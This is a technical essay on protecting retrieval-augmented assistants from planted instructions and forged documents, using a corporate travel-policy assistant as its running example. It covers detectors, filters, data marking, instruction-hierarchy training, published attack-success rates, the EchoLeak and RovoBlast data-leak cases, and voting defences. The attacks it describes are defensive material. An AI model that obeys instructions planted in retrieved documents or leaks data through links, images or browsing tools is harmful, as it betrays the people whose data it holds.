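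1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If each request retrieves ten passages and false alarms are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would cause about 1% of requests to lose at least one clean passage. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest false-alarm rate among the frontier models in *BrowseSafe++*, flagged 3.8% to 4.8% of clean pages. At those rates, 32% to 39% of requests would lose at least one.

The harm from false positives depends on whether the application drops only the flagged passage or rejects the whole request. If it drops the passage and the answer depends on just one of the ten, the chance of losing the necessary passage is still 1%. If it rejects the request, all 9.6% of requests with a false positive fail. Liu measured the effect of rejecting whole requests directly and found that one ProtectAI classifier flagged 30% of clean texts in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

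The calculation wrongly assumes that errors are random. A detector that scores only the passage will give the same passage the same score every time. If it misclassifies "Employees must obtain a director's approval" as a planted instruction, the approval rule will be missing from every answer, and a grounding check won't detect the omission. Company policies contain many such sentences. Detectors also make stranger mistakes. For example, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." an attack score of 1.00.

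As with grounding checks, most alarms will be false if real attacks are rare. A detector that flags 1% of clean passages will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 passages retrieved. Scanning passages when they are indexed would reduce this to a manageable number, since the same detector would flag about 50 clean passages in an index of 5,000. A person could review and approve these once, and would only need to check them again if their text changed.

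Cleaning up the text before screening it can also reduce false alarms. In Liu's tests, removing HTML formatting from software documentation lowered PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. Microsoft suggests recording attacks without blocking them while investigating false alarms, and considering an exemption for trusted sources. An exemption is reasonable for a travel policy that only two people can edit, but it would be risky for a shared folder, where anyone with access could plant an instruction that no detector would scan.

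### MINE: keeping only what answers the question

A different approach is to keep the text that helps answer the question and discard the rest, without trying to recognise attacks. An instruction to advertise running shoes has little to do with hotel limits, so it should drop out. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, turn this idea into a filter that needs no training on attacks. It works as follows:

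1. Software splits the retrieved text at sentence boundaries and merges short sentences until each piece has at least 50 characters.
2. An embedding model turns the question and each piece into embeddings, scaled to length 1.
3. Every piece starts with the same weight, and the weights always add up to 1.
4. Over 20 rounds, the software adjusts the weights to raise a score that rewards relevance and penalises variety.
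5. It keeps the pieces with the highest weights (5 for short texts and 40 for long ones), puts the heaviest first, and tells the model to answer only from them.

The score depends on *c*, the weighted average of the pieces' embeddings, also scaled to length 1. With *q* as the question's embedding, *e*ᵢ as the embedding of piece *i* and *w*ᵢ as its weight,

relevance = −½ log(1 − cos(*q*, *c*)²)

spread = sum over pieces *i* of *w*ᵢ |*e*ᵢ − *c*|²

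score = relevance − 0.4 × spread

The relevance term estimates mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Under Phan and colleagues' simplifying assumption, the term depends only on cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.6 gives a relevance of 0.22, and 0.8 gives 0.51.

The spread term penalises pieces that are far from the average. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(*e*ᵢ, *c*), so a piece with a similarity of 0.9 to the average has a squared distance of 0.2, while one with a similarity of 0.4 has a squared distance of 1.2. An off-topic instruction lowers the score both by pulling the average away from the question and by increasing the spread.

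With a small Llama model, removing the spread term raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 12.0%. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, simply keeping the five pieces most similar to the question let through 7.6% of attacks, compared with 0.6% for MINE.

Phan and colleagues tested MINE on four datasets. Inj-SQuAD and Inj-TriviaQA contain factual questions with short texts. LC-Inj-SQuAD uses 694 of the Inj-SQuAD questions, with texts that a language model expanded to an average of 4,032 words. InjecAgent tests whether planted instructions can make an assistant use the wrong tool. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B on the three question sets, averaged over five styles of attack. Each cell shows the share of questions answered correctly, then the attack success rate.

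| Defence | Inj-SQuAD | LC-Inj-SQuAD | Inj-TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% / 70.5% | 29.9% / 75.5% | 40.1% / 68.2% |
| Repeating the question after the documents | 68.2% / 29.4% | 69.9% / 25.5% | 71.6% / 26.9% |
| Trained detector that removes instructions | 69.0% / 0.0% | 72.1% / 0.0% | 78.7% / 0.0% |
| MINE | 91.9% / 0.6% | 89.3% / 0.4% | 94.0% / 0.5% |

The trained detector stopped every attack in these tests but often left the model unable to answer. Against the most disguised style of attack on Inj-SQuAD, only 4% of answers were correct, compared with 92% for MINE, probably because the detector had deleted the evidence along with the instruction. On InjecAgent, MINE cut the attack success rate from 96.5% to 2.1%, but the share of usable responses also fell, from 98.8% to 90.2%.

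MINE is also fast, because it shortens the text the model has to process. On long texts without attacks, MINE took 0.78 seconds on average to filter and answer, compared with 1.13 for repeating the question and 2.06 for the trained detector. On short texts, repeating the question was faster, at 0.39 seconds compared with 0.52 for MINE.

### When the instruction is in a relevant passage

A planted instruction can only take effect if the search returns it. Mu and colleagues note that in corpus poisoning, the planted text must resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. The brochure's instruction will therefore tend to arrive inside a passage about hotel prices.

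MINE can handle this if the instruction is off topic. It scores pieces one or two sentences long, so it can discard the instruction and keep the prices around it, which a detector that drops whole passages would lose.

Relevance no longer separates an injected instruction from the evidence when both are about hotel prices. Phan and colleagues tested attackers who knew exactly how MINE worked and matched their instructions to the topic. The attack success rate rose to 4.8% on short texts and 23.2% on long ones, where accuracy fell to 65%. MINE still had the highest accuracy of the defences tested, but attacks on long texts succeed too often for an assistant using it to book rooms unsupervised.

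The filter can also remove something the user needs. On Inj-SQuAD without attacks, it lowered accuracy only from 92.5% to 92.2%, but the researchers had kept only questions that a single piece of text could answer. The travel question, "How much may a hotel room cost?", needs both the $210 limit and the rule about directors' approval, and the approval rule is less similar to the question. Ten passages of 800 tokens contain roughly 300 sentences, and MINE would keep 40 pieces. If the approval rule isn't among them, the employee gets an incomplete answer.

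Reordering can also change what a sentence refers to. "Anything above that requires a director's approval" is clear after the sentence about the hotel limit, but MINE might place it after one about meals. Phan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with tables and code, which don't split neatly into sentences. A company that keeps its hotel limits in a table would need a different way to split the text.

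### Labels that switch off Amazon's filter

A detector can't help if it never receives the passages. On Amazon Bedrock, whether it does depends on how the application labels them. AWS lists the possible labels, which work as follows for a retrieved passage:

| Label on the passage | Grounding check | Prompt-attack filter |
|---|---|---|
| `grounding_source` | Uses it as the source | Skips it |
| `guard_content`, or no label | Treats it as the answer to be checked | Scans it |
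| Both labels | Uses it as the source | Scans it |

The travel assistant has both protections only in the last row. The setup in the first row is an easy mistake because the grounding check works normally and nothing looks wrong.

Applications that use Amazon's InvokeModel interface mark text with tags. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the prompt-attack filter doesn't check prompts that have no tags. Amazon's other filters scan the whole untagged prompt, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. To get both grounding checks and attack detection, developers have to put the grounding tag inside the tag for guarded content. The guide to tags says that nesting isn't allowed, but this presumably means putting a tag inside another of the same kind.

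AWS's general advice suggests that RAG applications might need to evaluate only the user's input, not search results. That avoids false alarms on trusted documents, but it also leaves the hotel brochure unscreened. AWS defines prompt attacks as "user prompts", so it is unclear how well the filter recognises instructions in documents, even when the labels are right.

Developers can instead scan passages before building the prompt. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a separate check that returns a score from 0 to 1 and leaves the decision to the application. A developer could run this check on each passage when the search returns it, or on each document when it enters the index.

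Microsoft says its older Foundry portal similarly requires developers to put markers around retrieved documents before the service can scan them for planted instructions. The same markers make the documents available to the groundedness check, so developers can use both protections. A team can test its setup on either platform by planting a harmless instruction in a document, asking a question that retrieves that document, and checking whether the filter reports an attack.

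## Keeping instructions in documents from taking effect

If the hotel brochure gets past the detector, its planted instruction reaches the model along with the travel policy. The damage depends on how likely the model is to obey the instruction and on what the assistant can do if the model obeys. Developers make obedience less likely by marking retrieved text as data and by training models to ignore instructions in it. They limit the damage by restricting the assistant's links, tools and permissions. Britain's cybersecurity agency argues that organisations should rely mainly on these restrictions.

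### Why the flaw may be permanent

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published this argument in December 2025. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares the problem with an older attack on websites. (The agency withholds most staff surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.)

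SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website inserts visitors' text directly into these commands, so a visitor can type instructions that the database will carry out. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value, whatever it contains. This solves the problem completely because databases handle commands and values differently.

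Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The travel assistant's standing instructions, the employee's question and the brochure reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as thorough a fix as SQL injection.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that lets someone use permissions they don't have themselves. The hotel isn't allowed to read employees' travel records, but the travel assistant is, and instructions in the hotel's brochure could get the assistant to read them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy. If they can't fix this one, they should put ordinary software between the model and anything harmful. Where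 the remaining risk is too high, he advises that the task may not suit a language model.

Models have no built-in boundary between instructions and other text, so there is no guarantee that they will ignore instructions planted in a document. This doesn't determine how often they fail. Models also have no built-in boundary between French and German, yet they rarely confuse the two. Planted instructions are different because an attacker can keep trying versions until one works, while nobody is searching for sentences that make a model confuse French with German.

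Companies that train models largely accept the first half of this argument. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. But the companies argue that training can make successful attacks rare. The practical disagreement is about how rare those attacks must be before an assistant can safely be given access to private data or a company credit card.

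### Marking retrieved text as data

The cheapest way to discourage obedience is to show the model which text came from a document. Researchers at Microsoft introduced a family of such methods, called spotlighting, in 2024. It has three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the retrieved text. The standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything between the markers.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words of the retrieved text, so that every part of it looks different from the instructions.
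- Encoding converts the retrieved text into a code, such as Base64, which writes any text with 64 standard characters. The standing instructions tell the model to decode it and use it only as information.

Delimiting is the easiest of these methods to add and probably the weakest. In a long brochure, a planted instruction can be thousands of words from the nearest marker. Delimiting works better if outsiders don't know the marker, so the application should choose a new one for each request.

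Datamarking keeps the signal next to every word but makes the prompt longer. Ten 800-token passages contain about 6,000 words, so putting a mark between words could add up to 6,000 tokens. Encoding separates the texts most clearly, but the model has to decode the policy correctly, and a weak model might turn $210 into $270. With either method, the platform should keep an unaltered copy of the passages for the grounding check, because entailment models are trained on ordinary prose.

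Marking works well against attackers who don't expect it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated assistant that Liu used to test detectors, and found an attack success rate as low as 1%. In the résumé-screening test described earlier, marking stopped all 72 attacks. David C recommends marking and notes that even simple tags around outside text can help, but only as a way to make attacks harder.

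### Training models to rank instructions by source

A mark works only if the model acts on it, and training is meant to make it do so. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's standing instructions rank highest, the user's come next, and text from searches and tools ranks lowest. The training examples contain instructions at several levels. The model learns to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones and to ignore it if it conflicts with them.

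Under this ranking, the travel assistant should answer in French if an employee asks it to, because the developer has no objection. It should not waive the hotel limit for an employee or follow instructions in a brochure. But a blanket rule against instructions in documents would be too crude. The travel policy contains many instructions to employees, which the assistant has to report without carrying them out. An employee may also ask the assistant to follow a checklist in a document, which gives the document some of the employee's authority.

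StruQ, also from 2024, makes the boundary between instructions and data harder to forge. It reserves special tokens to separate the two, and software deletes anything resembling those tokens from the retrieved text, so no brochure can contain a real separator. The developers also fine-tune the model on examples in which the data sometimes includes a planted instruction and the correct answer does not follow it. This partly answers David C's objection, because ordinary software enforces the boundary in the prompt. But the model has only learned to respect that boundary, and it can fail to do so in unfamiliar cases.

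SecAlign, a later method, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The good answer does what the user asked, and the bad one obeys the planted instruction. If *P* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *P*₀ is the probability before this training, then

margin = log(*P*(good) / *P*₀(good)) − log(*P*(bad) / *P*₀(bad))

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−β × margin)))

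Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's weights to widen the margin. The constant β sets how much a given margin reduces the loss. Suppose the good answer is "The limit is $210" and the bad one is "No limit applies at this hotel." If training doubles the probability of the first and divides that of the second by 50, the margin rises from 0 to log 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. StruQ only raises the probability of good answers, whereas SecAlign also lowers the probability of the specific answer the attacker wants.

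In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attackers who adapted to each defence defeated most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. The 12 included spotlighting, StruQ and a successor to SecAlign. The original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

Developers have responded by using adaptive attackers themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in OpenAI's other models so that the company can fix them before wide release. OpenAI says it trained the model because human testers can't keep up with new models and because the latest ones already score close to the maximum on common tests.

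### Injection rates in 2026

Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, which describe how a model performed before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September, is unusually detailed. The table gives the share of attempted attacks that succeeded, first without Anthropic's additional protections and then with them. In most rows, the protection is a detector that scans text before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second classifier also blocks dangerous actions.

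| Test | Without protections | With protections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from public competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Controlling a computer, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

All five rows describe the same model, so a single "injection rate" means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. The first row comes from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks are meant to make the model leak private data, destroy files or send money. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. Among other developers' models, the best result was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

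However, fixed attacks go out of date. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, its attack success rate within 15 attempts on this benchmark was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. By September it was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from Gray Swan's new competitions to its results. The attacks had improved, and Opus 5 was probably no weaker than before.

The last row is close to a worst case. The attacking software had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setup, and repeated failures may give them away. Anthropic therefore regards the result as a stress test, not a forecast. Still, with the detector on, the attacking software succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

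All the successful attacks in that row went through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers when one of Anthropic's safety filters blocks a request to Fable 5.1. The filters diverted about 64% of requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack, though these may have been easier because the filters had diverted the others. Even so, a company that sends some questions to an older or cheaper model should test that model too.

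The detector's benefit also varied by model. It prevented about 77% of the otherwise successful attacks on Fable 5.1, but only 19% of those on Claude Sonnet 5, where the attack success rate fell from 19.47% to 15.76%. If the detector had worked equally well for both, Sonnet 5's rate would have been about 4.4%. A company can't estimate the combined failure rate of the model and the detector by multiplying their separate failure rates, because the attacks that succeed against the model may be the same ones the detector misses.

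Rates per attempt understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have given the attacker a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.822²⁰), so some scenarios evidently resisted nearly every attempt.

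Those two percentages equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. The computer test of Fable 5.1 seven months later also had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, and the attacker succeeded in two scenarios. The improvement is large, though the attacking software may have changed in between.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Cheaper models are also catching up. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers, though not on Gray Swan's benchmark.

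OpenAI publishes the share of attacks that fail against its models. GPT-6 Sol, the model for paying ChatGPT users, scored 99.99% on direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and 97.13% on indirect injection, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The indirect-injection score is the relevant one for RAG. In an earlier model, too, more attacks succeeded through tools and outside content than through chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

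That figure may also overstate the model's resistance. 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI used the GPT-Red method both to train GPT-6 Sol against malicious instructions and to test it. A model could do better against GPT-Red than against an attacker it wasn't trained on. The tests also differ too much to compare the figure directly with Anthropic's.

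Even a low attack success rate matters when one document reaches many people. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an assistant that summarises it. At a 0.1% success rate, an average of one assistant would follow the email's injected instructions. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

These tests mostly count drastic actions, such as leaking data or deleting files. Using a brochure to make the travel assistant recommend one hotel over another would do less harm, but the published rates don't show how often such an attack would succeed. Models may be more easily misled when the requested behaviour looks harmless.

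### What leaked in two products

Two cases from widely used office assistants show what can happen when a model follows injected instructions. The first is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025. Cross notes that an outsider could use indirect injection to extract data without the user doing anything. Users therefore could not protect themselves by avoiding suspicious links or refusing a request.

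The second case involves Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian that can search a company's project records, messages, files and databases. In August 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed a flaw in Rovo that it named RovoBlast. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that one click on a prepared link put an outsider's instructions into the user's session. The instructions came through the link rather than a retrieved document, but what followed would be the same either way.

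Rovo could fetch internal material and send it outside the company with its web-browsing tool, without giving a warning or asking for confirmation. Varonis described Rovo's protections against untrusted prompts as "almost non-existent". Because Rovo performed every step, the log looked like ordinary research.

Atlassian has since fixed the flaw. Customers can't remove Rovo from Atlassian's products entirely, but Varonis also advised them to disconnect services that the assistant doesn't need, keep legal, personnel and financial records out of its reach, and switch off browsing for teams that don't use it. These measures would also reduce the damage from any future flaw.

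### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Like David C's advice, Varonis's relies on ordinary software to restrict what the assistant can do. OpenAI appears to agree. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance recommends designing systems so that successful attacks have limited impact.

The first restriction limits how data can leave the application. Opening a link or loading an image sends a request to an outside server, and that request can carry data. Some chat windows load images automatically, so the user doesn't have to click anything. An application can remove links and images from answers, or allow only addresses on a fixed list. Employees would no longer be able to click through to a hotel's website, but they could still have citations, because the application can build links to source documents from the index's own records instead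 of letting the model write them.

The next restriction is to make tools read-only. If the travel assistant can look up bookings but not change them, a planted instruction can't cancel anyone's room. But a read-only tool can still leak data. A web search, for example, sends the search terms outside the company even though it changes nothing on the company's systems. A company should therefore treat search and browsing as ways for data to leave, particularly if the same assistant can read private files.

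When a task requires the assistant to change something, human approval limits the damage, provided that the person can see what will really happen. The confirmation screen should take the hotel, dates and price from the booking request itself, because a misled model could describe a $400 room as within the limit. Approval also becomes less effective with repetition, since people who approve fifty ordinary bookings a week may not look closely at the next one.

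Anthropic's browser protections use a classifier to decide which actions to block, which reduces the number of approvals. No attack succeeded in 110 scenarios, but the true success rate in similar scenarios could be as high as about 3% (when no attack succeeds, the usual upper estimate is 3 divided by the number of trials). The classifier is itself a model, so it doesn't meet David C's standard for a dependable limit.

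A fixed rule in the booking system could block any room above $210 unless a director's approval is on file, and no text in a brochure can change that rule. Such rules are the strongest limits in this section, but someone has to write them in advance. They work for prices and permissions but help little with vague standards, such as whether a hotel is suitable.

David C also endorses a broader rule from a social media discussion, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Once the travel assistant has read the hotel's brochure, it should be able to do only what the company would let the hotel do, so it should not be able to read travel records.

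The Record quotes the rule's author as admitting that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". In a RAG system, retrieving a single passage written by an outsider triggers the rule. If outsiders wrote 5% of the passages in the index, and each request retrieved ten at random, the assistant would lose its privileges in 40% of requests (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Keeping brochures in a separate index, and searching it only for questions about particular hotels, would reduce that share.

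Logs can reveal an attack in progress, though they can't prevent one. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign. He recommends recording enough of the assistant's inputs, outputs and actions to notice it.

### Keeping documents from choosing actions

A company may not want to remove the assistant's tools whenever it reads outside text. The alternative is to separate the reading from the decisions. David C credits researchers at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major papers on this approach, in 2025. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to book a room near the Lyon office within the limit. One such design would work as follows:

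1. A planning model receives the employee's request but no documents. It writes a fixed list of steps: find the limit, find partner hotels in Lyon, compare prices, ask for approval, book.
2. Ordinary software carries out the steps in order.
3. When a step requires reading a brochure, a second model does the reading. It has no tools and can return only the fields that the plan asks for, such as a hotel's name and price.
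4. The software checks that each field has the right form and passes it to the next step.

A planted instruction reaches only the second model, which can't book, send or delete anything. The plan already exists, so the brochure can't add a step to it. This restores some of the separation that makes parameterised queries safe. The employee's request serves as the database command, and the brochure can only supply values for it.

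The design stops documents from choosing actions, but they can still supply false data to actions the employee requested. For example, the brochure for a hotel that charges $260 could get the second model to return $190, and the software would book the hotel as within the limit. Basing approval on the price in the hotel's booking system instead of the brochure would catch this.

Free text is a further weakness because, unlike a price, which has to be a number, a summary of the brochure can contain anything, including the planted instruction. The software must then show the summary to the employee without passing it to any model that has tools. Flexible tasks are also harder, because the planning model can't respond to what the documents say. If the policy requires a special form for trips to France, a plan written beforehand has no step for it.

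This design adds little for the plain travel assistant, which only answers questions and so takes no actions that text in a brochure could trigger. Removing outside links and images from its answers would block the main way it could leak data, with much less effort.

### What a grounding check adds

The accuracy tests described earlier measured only unsupported answers, so they don't show how much a platform's existing grounding check protects against planted instructions. But some outcomes are predictable from how these checks work. In the table below, the sources include both the policy and the brochure.

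| What the misled assistant does | Likely result of the grounding check |
|---|---|
| Makes a claim that appears in neither document | Flags it |
| Adds an advertisement copied from the brochure | Passes it, unless a separate relevance check objects |
| Repeats the brochure's claim that no limit applies | Passes it, unless the check looks for contradictions |
| Leaves out the rule about directors' approval | Passes it |
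| Sends travel records to an outsider, then answers correctly | Passes it |

Only the first row is a clear success, and that case is probably uncommon. A planted instruction meant to make the assistant state something usually has to mention it, so the words are already in the source. A careful checker might distinguish an instruction to make a claim from evidence for it, but one that relies on matching names and numbers would not.

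Amazon's relevance score might catch the advertisement, but in a streamed answer one correct sentence about the hotel limit could carry it through.

A check that looks for contradictions, such as RT4CHART, has a better chance with the third row, but only if the policy is among its sources. If the search returned only the brochure, nothing would contradict the claim.

The company can improve its chances of flagging the brochure's claim by checking claims about travel rules against the policy alone, where that claim would have no support. Checking every claim this way would also reject correct information that only the brochure contains, such as the hotel's address, so the application would first have to separate claims about travel rules from other claims.

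No choice of sources lets the grounding check catch the case in the last row. In Anthropic's email example, the user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but the assistant also forwards a month of internal messages. The summary can still be accurate and fully grounded, and the check examines only the summary, after the messages have been sent. An answer can also leak data before the check finishes if the chat window displays text as it arrives, because an image in the answer may already have loaded.

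A large language model acting as the judge is also exposed to the attack, because it has to read the brochure to check the answer, and the planted instruction could influence its verdict. Small entailment models are less exposed because they return only a score and are not trained to follow instructions, though unusual text can still make that score wrong. Whichever kind of judge the platform uses, the component that reads outside documents should not have access to tools.

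## Answering when some documents have been falsified

The forged notice that gives the hotel limit as $400 can get past both the injection detector, because it contains no instruction, and the grounding check, because it supports the answer. Approving sources before indexing keeps out some forgeries, but one that gets through can determine the answer by itself. Another kind of defence changes how the model combines the retrieved passages, so that a few false ones can't outweigh the rest.

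### How few forged documents are enough

Mu and colleagues point out that a forged document, once retrieved, must still be misleading enough to override what the model learned in training. That is easy for the hotel limit, because the model learned nothing about it in training.

One false document can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) planted a single false passage among ten. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, then gave the attacker's answer to 37% of general-knowledge questions and 80% of questions about recent news. Without any documents, it could answer 30% of the general questions but only 8% of the news questions, which may be part of the reason for the gap. Questions about a company's internal rules are more like the news questions, because a model probably can't answer them without documents.

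Attacks succeed more often when more documents are forged. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted up to five forged documents per question in an index, and the search returned five passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, one forgery succeeded on 20% to 33% of questions, depending on the question set, and five succeeded on 64% to 88%. The models in this section's studies are small or old, and none of the studies gives a success rate without defences for a model released in 2026.

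### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, uses a strategy they call isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question using one passage at a time, or replies that it doesn't know, and software then combines the answers. If ten passages are retrieved, a forged one can corrupt the answer drawn from it but not the other nine answers.

For multiple-choice questions, combining the answers is a simple majority vote. Free text is harder, because "$210" and "The limit is $210 a night" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so a passage that repeats "$400" ten times adds only one to the count. It keeps a keyword if the number of answers containing it is at least

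min(0.2 × *n*, 3)

where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords, without the passages. If eight passages produce answers, a keyword needs to appear in two of them, so a lone "$400" drops out. Two forgeries would put "$400" on the list beside "$210", and the model would have to choose.

Another version combines the answers while the model is writing. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model gives with each passage separately, so no passage can add more than 1 to a token's total. This keeps more of the detail in long answers, but it is impractical with a model such as GPT-3.5, which would need a new set of calls for every token.

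### When the vote is safe

Suppose an attacker has planted *p* passages. Among the untouched passages, let *w* be the number of votes for the leading answer and *r* the number for the runner-up. The leading answer is certain to win if

*w* − *r* > *p*

because the attacker can add at most *p* votes to the runner-up. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

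Suppose the company has widely announced its new hotel limit of $210. The search returns ten passages, of which seven support $210, one still supports $180, and two give no answer. The worst-case attacker replaces passages that support $210 with forgeries that support $180.

| Passages replaced | Votes for $210 | Votes for $180 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | $210 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | $210 |
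| 2 | 5 | 3 | $210 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

The correct answer is therefore safe against two replaced passages but not three. An attacker who wants the assistant to answer $400 would need to replace four, because no honest passage supports that figure. With only three replacements, $400 would lose by 4 votes to 3.

An attacker who can only add documents is also weaker than one who can replace them, because each addition pushes out the lowest-ranked passage, regardless of what that passage supports. If the two passages without an answer rank last, three additions leave $210 ahead by 6 votes to 4. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions when an attacker added one passage, but only 59% when the attacker replaced one.

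The guarantee protects the result of the vote, whether or not that result is true. If seven passages came from before March and only the new policy gave $210, it would protect the outdated figure of $180. The count also assumes that an attacker must plant each passage separately. But software may split one long forgery into several passages, so a company should allow one vote per document or, better still, one per author.

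### Accuracy and cost

On the news questions, Mistral-7B was right 69% of the time when given all ten passages together and 71% with RobustRAG's keyword method. After Xiang and colleagues planted one false passage, accuracy was 16% without the defence and 72% with it. The defence also cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%. Each set had only 100 questions, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful.

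The defence was guaranteed to give correct answers to only 38% of the news questions. It held on many others in the tests, but a cleverer forgery might still change those answers.

The defence can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the news questions fell from 65% to 56%. Wei and colleagues found a much larger drop on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, where RobustRAG cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 81% to 43%. A model that reads one passage at a time can't combine the hotel limit in one passage with the approval rule in another.

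Putting several passages in each group helps with this. Mistral-7B lost 7 points on the news questions with the token-by-token version, and groups of three eliminated that loss. But ten passages make only four such groups, and two forgeries in different groups would corrupt half of them.

With ten passages, the keyword method needs eleven model calls, ten for the separate answers and one for the final answer. Wei and colleagues measured only 3.4 times the usual running time, because each of the first ten calls reads a single passage and those calls can run in parallel.

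### When only one document has the answer

Voting works well for questions with short answers that many independent sources repeat, such as the name of the highest mountain. It works less well for long answers because few keywords recur across them. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, the keyword method lowered their average quality score from 78 to 65 out of 100.

The question about the hotel limit has a short answer, but in most companies only the travel policy would state it. The policy and the forged notice would then have one vote each. RobustRAG's keyword threshold would drop to 0.4, so both "$210" and "$400" would stay on the list. A second forgery would give the attacker a majority. Xiang and colleagues don't try to defend against such cases. They argue that even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone if there were as many forged passages as useful ones.

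Even on the open web, the correct answer can have only a small majority. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, checked the search results for three sets of factual questions and found that only 19% to 31% of the documents contained the correct answer word for word. Others may have worded it differently, but a few forged documents can overturn a lead of two or three votes in ten.

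The separate answers are still useful to the travel assistant because they reveal the conflict. The application can show the employee both figures with their sources, or refer the question to the travel office, instead of letting the model pick a figure.

### Looking for passages that agree

ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each passage separately, but it uses those answers only to choose which passages to trust:

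1. It discards passages that produce "I don't know".
2. An entailment model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. Software finds the largest set of passages with no contradictions among them. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The model reads the chosen passages together and writes the final answer.

The model gets the full text in the last step, so it can combine facts and write long answers. The table shows Shen and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini with ten passages. The middle columns give accuracy on news questions, and the last column gives a quality score out of 100.

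| Method | No attack | Forgery ranked first | Forgery ranked last | Biographies, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passages together | 77% | 45% | 55% | 81 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80 |

With a perfect entailment model, this method would exclude every forgery as long as fewer than half of the relevant passages were forged. Shen and colleagues also simulated a model that missed 20% to 40% of the contradictions between honest and forged passages and wrongly reported contradictions between 5% of honest pairs. Forgeries rarely got into the chosen set until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were forged. With Mistral-7B, the whole procedure took 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 for ordinary RAG.

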